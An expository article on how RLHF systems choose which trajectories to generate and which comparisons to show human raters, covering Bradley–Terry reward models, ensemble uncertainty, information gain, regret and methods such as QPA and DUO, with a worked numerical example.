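# Exploration for informative feedback in reinforcement learning from human feedback

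## How RLHF learns a reward from queries

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine by showing people samples of its behaviour and asking which they prefer. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a formula that scores what the machine does, and the machine learns by trial and error to score highly. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of training a robot to scramble an egg, where a simple formula based on the robot's sensor readings may well reward behaviour that doesn't accomplish the task. RLHF replaces the formula with a reward model, a second program that learns from human judgements to predict how good a piece of behaviour is. The method was developed on simulated robots and video games, and became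 famous when OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT.

Human attention is scarce in RLHF. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, paid raters took three to five seconds to answer the average question and could judge less than 1% of the agent's behaviour. The choice of questions therefore matters a good deal. Since every question is about something the agent did, the agent has to try a behaviour before raters can judge it.

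### States, actions and trajectories

Take Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot on which researchers test control algorithms. At any instant the robot is in a *state*: its height, the angles of its joints, the speed at which each is turning. The controlling program, or *agent*, picks an *action*, here a set of torques for the joints, and the physics simulator computes the next state. The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it picks, usually a probability for each possible action in each state. Running the policy for a while produces a *trajectory* τ, the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. Any unbroken stretch of a trajectory is a *segment*. If every step carries a reward R(s, a), the *return* of the trajectory is the sum

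R(τ) = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. (The letter R does double duty, for the reward of a step and the return of the whole.) An agent that could observe R would simply look for the policy with the highest expected return.

In RLHF the agent cannot observe R. Christiano and colleagues wanted Hopper to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function. They watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and marked which clip was better, that the two were tied, or that they could not tell. After 900 such *queries*, in less than an hour, Hopper was doing one backflip after another and landing upright.

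The same terms apply to a language model, but the setup is simpler. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) treats the prompt as the state and the entire response as the action. The episode ends after the response, because the response does not determine the next prompt. The trajectory is therefore one step long, and the reward applies to the response as a whole. The rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one.

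### From comparisons to a reward

A rater's choice between two trajectories carries very little information, and the reward model has to turn many such choices into numbers. The prevalent method uses a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each trajectory has a return, and that the rater usually, though not always, prefers the higher one:

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(τ₂) − R(τ₁)))

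Suppose a backflip has a return of 3 and a stumble a return of 1. The exponent is then −2, exp(−2) is about 0.135, and the predicted probability that a rater picks the backflip is 1/1.135, or about 0.88. Equal returns give a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 5 gives more than 0.99. Christiano and colleagues compare this with the Elo ratings of chess, in which the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win. Because people sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious, they also assumed a 10% chance that any answer is random, which caps the predicted probability at 0.95.

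Fitting the reward model uses the same formula, but now the answers are known and the returns are not. Training adjusts the model, normally a neural network, to make the raters' answers as probable as possible, a method called maximum likelihood. If a rater chose the flip over the stumble, a network that scores the flip 3 and the stumble 1 gives that answer a probability of 0.88, and a network with the scores swapped gives it 0.12. The better network is the one with the larger product of these probabilities over all the comparisons collected. In practice, programs minimise the sum of the negative logarithms, which is equivalent (for this answer, 0.13 for the first network and 2.13 for the second). Each adjustment raises the chosen trajectory's score and lowers the rejected one's, with the largest changes where the network gave the rater's answer the lowest probability.

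The formula uses only the difference between two returns, so, as Lambert points out, adding 100 to both changes no prediction. No number of comparisons can therefore reveal whether a backflip's reward is 3 or 103, only that it is 2 higher than a stumble's. Christiano and colleagues fix the constant by shifting the learned rewards to an average of zero, and the constant does not affect an agent's choice between flipping and stumbling anyway. But learning only differences matters when choosing which comparisons to request. If raters have compared flips with flips and stumbles with stumbles, but never a flip with a stumble, their answers determine the gaps within each group, while the gap between the groups depends on how the network extrapolates. Language models have the same problem across prompts. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so raising all the scores on that prompt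 by the same amount would change no prediction.

RLHF infers the size of a reward gap from the raters' inconsistency. A rater who prefers the flip 88 times in 100 reveals a gap of 2, whereas one who prefers it every time shows only that its reward is higher. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) therefore note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a noisy rater can sometimes be more informative than a perfectly reliable one.

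### The training loop

The survey by Kaufmann and colleagues also gives a generic algorithm that covers most RLHF systems. It begins with a store of randomly generated trajectories, the replay buffer, and then repeats five steps:

1. Draw queries, typically pairs of segments, from the trajectories in the buffer.
2. Put the queries to the rater and add the answers to the data set.
3. Refit the reward model to the data set.
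4. Run the current policy and store the new trajectories in the buffer.
5. Train the policy, with the reward model's scores standing in for the missing reward.

The steps can run at the same time. In the system of Christiano and colleagues, the policy trains continuously while raters receive clips and send back answers. For language models, the loop may run only once. Lambert describes the early recipe used for OpenAI's InstructGPT, in which developers collected comparisons on about 33,000 prompts, trained one reward model, and then trained the language model against it. He writes that by 2026 the leading models go through many rounds.

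Step 4 supplies step 1, so the policy determines which queries are possible. If a Hopper has never left the ground, every clip in its buffer shows it standing, twitching or falling over. A rater can report that falling is worse than standing, but no number of such answers can show that a backflip would be better, because no clip contains one. A policy with no randomness in its actions narrows the range of clips further. *EnQuery* (2024), a paper on robot navigation, uses a single deterministic policy as its baseline. That policy's trajectories differ only because the experimenters change the start, the goal and the obstacles. The paper's own method runs an ensemble of policies instead.

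Trajectories that come from the policy currently in training are *on-policy*. The distinction matters because a policy changes as it learns, so answers about its earlier behaviour become outdated. Christiano and colleagues tested this by gathering all their queries at the beginning of training, and the results were poor. On the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. The reward model had captured only part of what the game rewards, and the policy had then moved to situations where the missing part mattered. When queries are spread throughout training, raters see the new behaviour and can correct the reward model.

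A language model starts from a better position than Hopper because it can already write before RLHF begins, so its first batch of responses will contain some worth comparing. But it is also more constrained. Lambert describes the usual penalty for moving away from the *reference policy*, the model as it was before RLHF. The penalty is meant to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. As a side effect, responses that the reference policy would hardly ever write remain rare in training, and raters seldom see them.

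### Choosing questions and producing behaviour

*Active learning*, the study of how a learner should choose its own questions, is older than RLHF. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) states its premise that an algorithm will need fewer labels if it chooses the data it learns from. In an example with 400 points in two overlapping clusters, a classifier reached an accuracy of 0.7 when trained on 30 labelled points picked at random, and 0.9 when trained on the 30 points it was least certain about. On a real task, sorting newsgroup posts about baseball from posts about hockey, accuracy after 30 labels was 0.73 with random selection and 0.81 with uncertainty-based selection.

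In most of this work the learner picks from a pool of unlabelled examples, and the pool is usually fixed. The newsgroup posts, for example, stay the same whatever the learner does. As Kaufmann and colleagues observe, an RLHF agent decides which trajectories to have labelled and also influences, through its behaviour, which trajectories exist. The first decision, *query selection*, is choosing which existing trajectories to show the rater. The second, *trajectory generation*, is choosing behaviour that will make better queries available.

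Most systems choose queries only from trajectories the agent has already generated. In a typical method, used in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024), the system samples segments uniformly from the replay buffer, scores the possible pairs by how uncertain the reward model is about them, and shows the rater the top few. The score a system uses to rank candidate queries is called its *acquisition function*. If a Hopper agent has only ever fallen over, even the best acquisition function can only select the most informative pair of falls. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore propose that agents generate some trajectories specifically to make queries more informative, which may mean behaving in ways that look bad.

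Active learning researchers have let learners make up their own queries, with mixed results. Settles describes an experiment by Baum and Lang in which a neural network learning to read handwriting generated images for people to label. Many were hybrids that people could not recognise as any character. A robot laboratory that designed its own yeast experiments cut the cost of materials a hundredfold compared with choosing experiments at random, but its answers came from measurements of yeast rather than from people. RLHF relies on people's answers, as the handwriting experiment did. An agent acting in a real environment or a simulator can show people only behaviour it can perform, which rules out impossible trajectories but not confusing ones.

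### Two kinds of uncertainty

To look for queries about which the reward model is uncertain, we have to specify which kind of uncertainty we mean. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is due to randomness, while *epistemic* uncertainty is due to ignorance and can be reduced with more information. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate the difference with two examples in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Asked whether a tossed coin will show heads or tails, a person can only answer fifty-fifty, and further study won't improve the prediction. A person who knows no Swahili would also answer fifty-fifty when asked whether *kichwa* means "head" or "tail", but could look the word up in a dictionary.

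Both kinds of uncertainty arise when a rater compares two clips. If the clips are about equally good, different raters will give different answers. The reward model may already correctly predict 0.5, and another hundred answers would not change that. If one clip shows something unlike anything in the data, the prediction may again be 0.5, but one answer could change it a lot. An output of 0.5 from a single reward model does not show which case applies.

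The most common remedy is an *ensemble*, several reward models that are trained separately and then compared. Suppose three models give the first clip a probability of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 of winning one comparison, and 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 of winning another. The average is 0.5 both times, but the variance is zero in the first comparison and 0.135 in the second, so the second is the better one to show the rater. Some systems instead rank queries by average entropy, which measures how unpredictable each model takes the answer to be. The average entropy is 1 bit for the first comparison and only 0.52 for the second, so these systems would choose the first, even though the models agree on it. Kaufmann and colleagues criticize average entropy for this reason, but report that it often does better than random choice in experiments.

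Christiano and colleagues used three reward models, each fitted to a different random resample of the answers. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and kept those with the highest variance across the models' predictions. Settles reports that committees of two or three models have worked well in other active learning. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) uses a more recent variant, which scores each pair from 0, when the ensemble is unanimous, to 1, when it splits evenly, and asks the human only about pairs that score above a set threshold. Christiano and colleagues call their own method a crude approximation, and found that on some tasks it did worse than picking queries at random.

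The more principled representation is a *Bayesian posterior*, a probability for every candidate reward function, revised after each answer. Suppose there are only two candidates, equally probable at the start. One scores the flip 2 above the stumble, and the other scores it 2 below. The rater picks the flip. That answer had a probability of 0.88 under the first candidate and 0.12 under the second, and because the two started out equally probable, those become their new probabilities. A second answer the same way raises the first candidate to 0.98. The remaining spread across candidates is the epistemic uncertainty, while the Bradley–Terry formula accounts for the raters' noise. The exact calculation is harder for real problems, which have many more candidates. Kaufmann and colleagues note that it tends to require simple forms, such as a reward that is a weighted sum of hand-chosen features,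 and that complex tasks may not fit them.

Ensembles are the most common method in practice because they scale to large neural networks, but their disagreement is only an estimate of uncertainty. Three networks trained on nearly the same clips of a robot falling over may predict similar rewards for a backflip, even though none of the clips showed one. The acquisition function will then rank the backflip as low in uncertainty.

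## Why an informative trajectory can be a bad one to follow

When an agent generates trajectories to produce better queries, as Kaufmann and colleagues propose, it must choose between visiting states and actions that may be bad but would help it learn the reward, and visiting those it currently estimates to be good.

Later in the survey, they say that they know of few works on this idea and describe one, *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Shu and colleagues, 2022), which steers an agent towards behaviour on which its reward models' predictions differ. Later work includes *SENIOR* (2025), which gives a robot a bonus for reaching states that people seem to favour but that it has seldom visited, and *UBP2* (2026), which plans trajectories using a score that combines expected return with uncertainty.

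*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of learning from bad options. Alice is tuning a program that buys flights. She likes low prices, but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the program's reward function until it picks the best flight on offer, a nonstop one for $7. The program learns nothing about overnight flights from her choice, and next time it buys a cheap overnight flight that she doesn't want. If it had asked her to choose between a $6 overnight flight and an $8 daytime flight, it would have learned that she minds flying overnight more than the extra cost, although she would have bought neither. In simulations, small queries that forced comparisons among inferior options led to better choices in new environments than asking for the best reward function in the whole set. The advantage appeared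 after as few as five queries.

Alice can compare two flights without boarding either, but a robot may have to carry out a bad trajectory before anyone can judge it. In that case, any harm the trajectory causes is done before the feedback arrives.

### What a visit teaches

Ordinary reinforcement learning has an exploration dilemma too. If Hopper could observe its reward, it would learn how good a leap was by trying it. A bad leap would reduce its reward, but the agent would always learn by how much.

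In RLHF, the Hopper agent gets no information about the reward when it leaps. The clip of the leap goes into the replay buffer and provides information about the reward only if the system picks it for a query and a rater answers. Most clips never receive an answer, and how informative an answer is also depends on the other clip in the pair.

An agent can suffer the consequences of following a bad trajectory without learning anything about the reward from it. It can also learn about a good trajectory from a comparison of two bad ones, because the same reward model scores all three and the bad ones may share some feature with the good one. The rater only needs to see the trajectories, so an agent that can predict how its environment behaves may be able to simulate them instead of carrying them out.

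*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth et al., 2017) describes a milder version of the tension, in which new trajectories should differ from existing ones to be informative but stay close to optimal to be useful. Most of the methods it reviews explore by adding some randomness to the policy, on the assumption that an agent that explores its environment will also explore the rater's preferences well enough.

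### Why novelty bonuses need not teach the reward

A more deliberate way to explore an environment is to give the agent a *novelty bonus*, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. This can make sense in RLHF, because an agent that has explored widely can ask a human about more of the environment. In the method of *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (2023), the agent first explores with only this kind of bonus as its reward, then asks a human about the region it has explored.

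A state can stop being novel while its reward remains uncertain, because that uncertainty depends on the feedback raters have given. Hopper may have hopped thousands of times both with its body upright and with its body bent. If no rater has compared the two, the agent lacks the feedback to tell which is better, but a novelty bonus doesn't reward it for returning to either. The agent can still collect the bonus by falling over in new ways, even though the reward model already correctly scores all of them as bad.

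An exploration bonus can fail to favour the informative action even when the agent needs no rater. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves a display switched off. Play keeps the display running, with random digits and colours that follow a rule the agent already knows. The display teaches the agent nothing about the machine, but its output stays varied, and one standard bonus is 1/√(N + 1) for an observation the agent has seen N times before. Over any run of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises the total bonus chooses play. Policies that maximise a reward for surprising observations also choose play, because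 the random digits stay unpredictable however long the agent watches them.

In the alarm example, which is about exploration in general, the agent could have learned the answer by looking. In RLHF, the agent cannot observe a rater's preferences in any state, so even after visiting every state, it doesn't know the reward until someone answers a query.

Novelty bonuses have still helped in practice. Liang and colleagues trained simulated robot arms on tasks such as opening a door or closing a window, using a program with access to the true reward in place of a human rater. They tested three novelty bonuses, which rewarded spreading visits widely over states, reaching states that a model failed to predict, and reaching states on which several predictive models disagreed. Adding these bonuses to an existing RLHF system made it learn faster, but a bonus for disagreement among the *reward* models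 worked better than all three on every task they considered. The experiments used five runs per method and a rater that never made mistakes, so they don't show how large the advantage would be with people. The results do fit the argument above, since new states supply material for queries, but disagreement among the reward models is a better guide to which material matters.

### Information gain

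To compare queries we need a measure of how much an answer would teach. The usual one is *information gain*, which Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, write in a form that is easy to compute for comparisons:

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | reward)]

H is entropy, the measure of unpredictability from the previous section. For a yes-or-no answer with probability p it is

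H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0 when the answer is certain. The first term in the information gain is the entropy of the answer as the agent predicts it now. For the second term, suppose that the agent knew the true reward function and work out how unpredictable the answer would still be, then average over the reward functions it considers possible. What remains after the subtraction is the unpredictability due to ignorance of the reward, which an answer can reduce.

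For the two comparisons in the previous section, the gain is zero where the three reward models agreed and 0.48 bits where they disagreed. Systems that rank queries by average entropy maximise the term that this formula subtracts.

Houlsby and colleagues show that the formula equals the expected fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs about the reward. That fall is hard to compute directly when the reward model has many parameters, but the formula only requires entropies over an answer with two possible values. They also stress that such measures do not take into account the decision the learner will eventually make, which they see as useful when nobody knows in advance what the model is for. An RLHF agent, however, must choose which policy to follow, and information about the reward may be irrelevant to that choice.

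### Regret and the quality of the final policy

Whether a bad but informative trajectory is worthwhile depends on who pays for it. Let J* be the expected return of the best policy, measured by the true reward, and let J₁, J₂, …, Jₙ be the expected returns of the policies that the agent follows in n episodes. Its *regret* is the total shortfall:

regret = (J* − J₁) + (J* − J₂) + … + (J* − Jₙ)

Every bad episode adds to this sum, no matter how much the agent learns from it. The alternative is to ignore performance during learning and judge only the final policy. The shortfall is then J* − J_final, which theorists call *simple regret*.

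Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, contrast two kinds of trial. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, the subjects are ill, so each wrong treatment does harm and the total regret matters. A cosmetics company that tests several formulas for a cream before selling one cares only about how good the chosen formula is.

Bubeck and colleagues also prove that minimizing total regret conflicts with minimizing simple regret. Their setting is the *multi-armed bandit*, a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts, where the player sees the payout of each machine tried. The lower the total regret a strategy guarantees, the higher the lower bound on its simple regret. To make simple regret fall as fast as possible, the player must give every machine a fixed share of the rounds. To minimize total regret, the player can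 try each inferior machine only about as often as the logarithm of the number of rounds, which doubles between a thousand rounds and a million. The result applies to long runs, and they found that strategies built for low total regret can also give the better final choice when rounds are few.

RLHF can resemble either the cosmetics trial or the medical trial. When a company trains a language model in-house, a bad response wastes a rater's time and some computing, but nobody relies on it, as in the cosmetics trial. A robot that damages things as it learns, or a chatbot that experiments on its users, is closer to the medical trial. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) evaluates only the final policy, as in the cosmetics trial, but its method differs from active learning that aims for an accurate reward model. Good behaviour during training, a good final policy and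 an accurate reward model are three different aims, and they can favour different queries.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent can perform only four trajectories. It knows how much the rater values everything in them except one feature, which is worth u each time it appears. The agent assigns probability 0.4 to u = 2 and 0.6 to u = 0. Trajectory A lacks the feature and has a return of 1. B has a return of u. C contains the feature three times and does damage that subtracts 9, for a return of 3u − 9. D lacks the feature and does damage that subtracts 6.

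| Trajectory | Return if u = 2 | Return if u = 0 | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| C | −3 | −9 | −6.6 |
| D | −6 | −6 | −6 |

If u is 2 the agent should follow B, and otherwise A. C and D are never worth choosing for their own sake.

A greedy agent, which always does what currently looks best, produces A every time. Its only query compares A with A, so it never learns u or discovers that B might be better. Real policies usually have some randomness, but the problem still matters in practice. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) notes that RLHF systems for language models typically draw both responses from the model itself. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) warns that two trajectories from one policy become more alike as the policy grows more deterministic, and proposes taking one from an older policy.

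Suppose the agent now asks the rater to compare A and B. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the rater prefers B with probability 0.73 if u is 2 and 0.27 if u is 0. The average probability under the agent's beliefs is 0.45, so the answer has an entropy of 0.99 bits. If the agent knew u, the entropy would still be 0.84 bits, so the information gain is 0.15 bits.

The gap in returns between C and D is three times as large as the gap between A and B, so the rater's noise matters less. The rater prefers C with probability 0.95 if u is 2 and 0.05 if u is 0. The predicted probability that the rater prefers C is 0.41, which gives an entropy of 0.98 bits. Knowing u would reduce the entropy to 0.28 bits, so the query yields 0.70 bits of information about u, more than four times as much as comparing A with B.

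Comparing C with D is informative because they are about equally bad and which one is worse depends on u. Their low quality alone would not make the comparison informative. Comparing B with D yields less than 0.001 bits, because B wins almost every time whatever u is. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) identifies the same problem in schemes that compare each new response with one from a fixed policy. If the fixed policy is very poor, the new response nearly always wins, so the comparisons provide little information.

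Without a query, the agent follows A and earns 1 per episode. If it asks about A and B, there is a 0.45 chance that the rater prefers B. If so, the probability that u is 2 rises from 0.4 to 0.64, B's expected return becomes 1.29, and the agent switches to B and gains 0.29 per episode. If the rater prefers A, the agent stays with A and gains nothing. The expected gain from this query is therefore 0.45 × 0.29, or about 0.13 per later episode. If the agent asks about C and D instead, there is a 0.41 chance that the rater prefers C. That answer raises the probability that u is 2 to 0.93 and B's expected return to 1.86, so the agent gains 0.86 per episode by switching to B. The expected gain from this query is 0.41 × 0.86, or about 0.35 per later episode. Knowing u for certain would give an expected gain of 0.4 per episode.

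We have to weigh these gains against the reward lost in producing the clips. Acting out A twice earns 2. Acting out A and B earns 1.8 on average, a loss of 0.2, while acting out C and D earns −12.6, a loss of 14.6.

| Pair | Information from one answer | Expected gain per later episode | Cost of acting out the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.15 bits | 0.13 | 0.2 |
| C and D | 0.70 bits | 0.35 | 14.6 |

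The A–B query recovers its lost reward within two episodes, while the C–D query takes 42. C–D gains only 0.22 more per episode than A–B but initially loses 14.4 more, so it overtakes A–B after about 65 episodes. An agent with 50 episodes left should ask about A and B, and one with 100 left should ask about C and D. If we judge only the final policy, or if the agent can show the rater accurate enough imagined versions of C and D, the lost reward no longer counts and C–D is better from the start.

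These calculations assume that the agent makes only one query. Twelve independent answers about A and B would raise the expected return by 0.36 per later episode, slightly more than one answer about C and D. Acting out A and B again for each answer would reduce return by a total of 2.4, while showing the same two clips to twelve raters would reduce it by only 0.2. If the clips were reused, C–D would never catch up in total return, but the agent would have used twelve answers instead of one. The better query therefore depends on whether saving the rater's time or avoiding the agent's mistakes matters more.

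Information gain also doesn't measure whether the agent can use what it learns. Suppose the unknown feature in C were replaced by one absent from A and B, with the same possible values and probabilities. Comparing C with D would still yield 0.70 bits, but no answer could change the choice between A and B, so the agent would have given up 14.6 for no benefit.

### Four answers to the dilemma

Researchers have addressed this dilemma in four ways. The agent can keep training for reward and ask about the trajectories it produces, relying on its policy's randomness to produce B. It can generate some trajectories solely to learn the reward, including ones as bad as C and D. It can follow a single policy that seeks both reward and uncertainty. Or it can seek only information that would help it choose between policies, so it would try to learn u but not the irrelevant feature.

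These answers differ on three points. The first is whether optimism gathers the right comparisons. Optimism means acting as if uncertain options were as good as the evidence allows, so an optimistic agent would try B, which might be worth 2, but never C, which is bad even in the best case. The second is how much exploration reduces the labelling needed. The third is what drawbacks informative trajectories have for the agent that produces them and the people who judge them.

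## The case for querying what reward-maximising training produces

The simplest response to the dilemma is to leave trajectory generation to ordinary training. The agent maximises the reward its model currently predicts, raters compare clips of the resulting behaviour, and nobody designs trajectories to be informative. Most RLHF systems work this way, partly because it is easy to build. Another good argument for it is that the reward model exists to train a policy, so its errors matter only where they affect that policy. Raters can see which errors have begun to affect it by watching its behaviour.

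### Errors that the policy finds

Suppose Hopper's reward model mistakenly gives a high score to lying down and kicking. While Hopper hops upright, the mistake does no harm. If the policy happens to try kicking, training makes it more frequent because it scores highly. Clips of kicking then enter the buffer, and raters compare them with clips of hopping and prefer the hopping. The refitted reward model scores kicking lower, and the policy abandons it. A policy that maximises predicted reward tends to end up wherever the prediction is too high, so it finds such errors without special exploration and without anyone having to guess in advance where they are.

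*Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation* (2024) describes how uncorrected errors in the reward model spread through the agent's value function, its estimate of the future return from each state and action. The value function absorbs the reward model's errors, and neural networks also tend to overestimate the value of behaviour that is missing from their data. An inflated value in one state raises the estimated value of the states leading to it, so the policy moves further in the wrong direction.

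Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make the argument more precise. Let ε be the average error of the reward model over the states and actions that the current policy visits. Let α be the further error, over the same states and actions, that the agent makes when it adds up predicted rewards to estimate a return. Then the agent's average error about its own returns is at most

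ε / (1 − γ) + α

The first term comes from adding an error of ε at the present step, γε at the next, γ²ε at the one after, and so on. With γ = 0.99, the value in their experiments, an average error of 0.01 per step can add up to an error of 1 in the return. Errors about behaviour the policy never produces do not enter the formula, so an answer that corrects them does not tighten the bound.

Hu and colleagues offer the bound as an intuition, and it covers only the policy the agent is following now. A small ε means the agent can judge its present behaviour accurately, but it may still fail to recognise a better policy that visits other states.

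### The 2017 system

Christiano and colleagues built the system that made this approach standard. They trained their policies with algorithms that learn from freshly generated trajectories, and drew pairs of clips from those trajectories, so the queries stayed close to current behaviour. They ranked the pairs by how much their three reward models disagreed, though they thought a better criterion would be the expected value of the information in an answer, which they left to future work.

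The approach worked well enough to influence later research. On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched one trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons answered by a program that knew the true reward, the agent did slightly better than one trained on that reward directly. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the agent came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on some games, but on Qbert it never learned to beat the first level.

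Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time, using 700 programmed answers per robotics task and 5,500 per game. Choosing queries at random beat the system's ranking on some tasks, while collecting every query at the start worked badly. The benefit of querying throughout training was therefore clearer than that of ranking the queries.

Their schedule reflected this. The first comparisons showed clips from an untrained policy. After that, the query rate fell in inverse proportion to elapsed time, so each doubling of training time received roughly the same number of answers. The early answers gave the policy a usable reward, and the later ones let the reward model adapt to new behaviour. The networks were small and the tasks were simple, and later researchers have had to establish how far either finding holds with newer algorithms.

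### Query–policy misalignment

Newer algorithms made the problem worse in one respect. PEBBLE, a 2021 system that many others build on, trains its policy on a replay buffer that includes old trajectories. Reusing them greatly reduces the simulation needed, but a query can then show behaviour the agent gave up long ago.

Hu and colleagues set out to explain why elaborate methods for picking informative queries often beat random selection only marginally. They attribute this to *query–policy misalignment*, meaning that the queries improve the reward model in places that the current policy doesn't visit. Their example is a robot that is learning to grasp blocks but receives advice about not harming people. The advice is correct and may well matter later, but it doesn't help the robot pick up a block now.

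In a small test, an agent had to cross a plane from one point to another and could ask only eight questions. Random selection and selection by ensemble disagreement both tended to pick clips from outside the policy's current range. Selecting from recent trajectories worked much better with the same number of questions. On three simulated walking and running tasks, Hu and colleagues also found that PEBBLE selected clips of actions the current policy was unlikely to take. Restricting PEBBLE to recent clips, with no other change, raised its scores considerably.

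Their full method, QPA, makes three changes to PEBBLE. It picks pairs at random from a small store of recent trajectories, usually the last ten, using a single reward model and no measure of uncertainty. It takes half of the policy's training data from the same store. It also cuts each labelled pair into 20 shorter pairs, so that each answer provides more training data. The table compares QPA with PEBBLE and SURF, which supplements the raters' answers with labels the reward model is confident about. A program with access to the true reward answered the queries, and the scores are average returns over five runs.

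| Task and number of answers | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walk, 60 | 205 | 544 | 672 | 949 |
| Walker walk, 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Walker walk, 150 | 571 | 830 | 862 | 949 |
| Cheetah run, 60 | 301 | 379 | 529 | 812 |
| Cheetah run, 140 | 499 | 591 | 648 | 812 |
| Quadruped walk, 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid stand, 5,000 | 28 | 45 | 79 | 503 |
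| Humanoid stand, 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |

With 60 answers, QPA did better than PEBBLE did with 150 on Walker walk and 140 on Cheetah run. That is a large reduction in answers, although all three changes contributed to it. The evidence is weaker on Quadruped walk, where the standard deviation across runs was about 300 for both methods, more than the gap between their results, and on opening a door with a robot arm, where QPA succeeded 84% of the time and PEBBLE 80%. QPA also beat PEBBLE on Cheetah run when two people, rather than the program, supplied 100 answers.

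Hu and colleagues also tested whether some exploration in the choice of queries would help. They drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole replay buffer and the rest from recent trajectories, and performance on the locomotion tasks fell. They conclude that when few answers are available, it is better to keep queries near the current policy. But the buffer contains only what the agent has already done, much of it clumsy behaviour from early training. The experiment shows that querying old behaviour is wasteful, but it does not test an agent that deliberately tries new behaviour, as Kaufmann and colleagues propose.

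### More variety near the policy

Querying only the latest trajectories may provide too little variety. When Hu and colleagues cut the store from ten trajectories to five, the results did not always improve, and they suspect that clips from such a small store are too similar. Two later methods try to choose from a wider range of clips while staying close to the current policy.

*DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the whole replay buffer but favours trajectories that the current policy might still produce. For each trajectory, it adds up the log-probabilities that the policy gives to the actions. It then measures how many standard deviations this total lies above the buffer's average, and samples trajectories in proportion to that number. If the average is −200 and the standard deviation is 50, a trajectory with a total of −100 is twice as likely to be sampled as one with −150,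 and a trajectory below −200 is never sampled. An old trajectory can therefore be sampled if the policy still behaves that way, whereas QPA would discard it because of its age.

DUO next cuts the sampled trajectories into segments, pairs them at random, and looks for pairs with high epistemic uncertainty. It drops every pair for which all the reward models predict the same preferred segment. It ranks the remaining pairs by the difference between the highest and lowest predicted probabilities, so predictions of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 give a score of 0.9. Predictions of 0.55, 0.7 and 0.99 differ by up to 0.44, but DUO drops the pair because all three are above 0.5.

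DUO's last step removes near-duplicate pairs. It lists each pair's predicted difference in reward at every timestep, groups pairs with similar lists, and queries only the most central pair in each group. Feng and colleagues compare predicted rewards rather than states because an agent can fail in many ways that look different but are equally bad, and a filter based on states would fill the batch with such failures.

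They tested DUO on seven simulated tasks, with a program answering the queries, and compared it with PEBBLE, SURF, QPA, MRN and RUNE (Liang and colleagues' method, which gives the agent a bonus for reward-model disagreement). DUO's final results were better than those of all the other methods on five tasks and slightly worse than QPA's on Cheetah run. On the seventh task, opening a door, all the methods reached the same final success rate, but DUO used about 2,760 queries and the others used nearly all of their budget, which the paper gives as 4,000 in one place and 5,000 in another. The budgets for the other tasks were 200 queries each for Walker walk and Cheetah run, 400 for opening a window, 1,000 for Quadruped walk, 4,000 for opening a drawer and 10,000 for moving an object into a hole. In a trial with one person who already knew the task, DUO used 150 answers to train a four-legged robot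 that stood and waved a hind leg in all ten evaluations, while the PEBBLE agent could hardly stand.

Part of DUO's advantage came from timing. Because it drops near-duplicates, it makes fewer queries per session and its budget lasts longer into training. When Feng and colleagues spread the rival methods' queries over a similar period on Quadruped walk, they all improved, although DUO still led. We would expect this if later queries correct errors that the policy has only just reached. DUO's lead over RUNE also shows that careful selection can achieve more than a simple exploration bonus. But DUO changes only which clips raters see, while RUNE changes what the agent does, so one system could use both.

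Proximal Policy Exploration (PPE) goes further. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that every policy update moves the agent slightly away from the behaviour raters have already compared. The reward model is least reliable just beyond that behaviour, and the next update depends on its predictions there, so asking raters about the policy's current behaviour may come too late.

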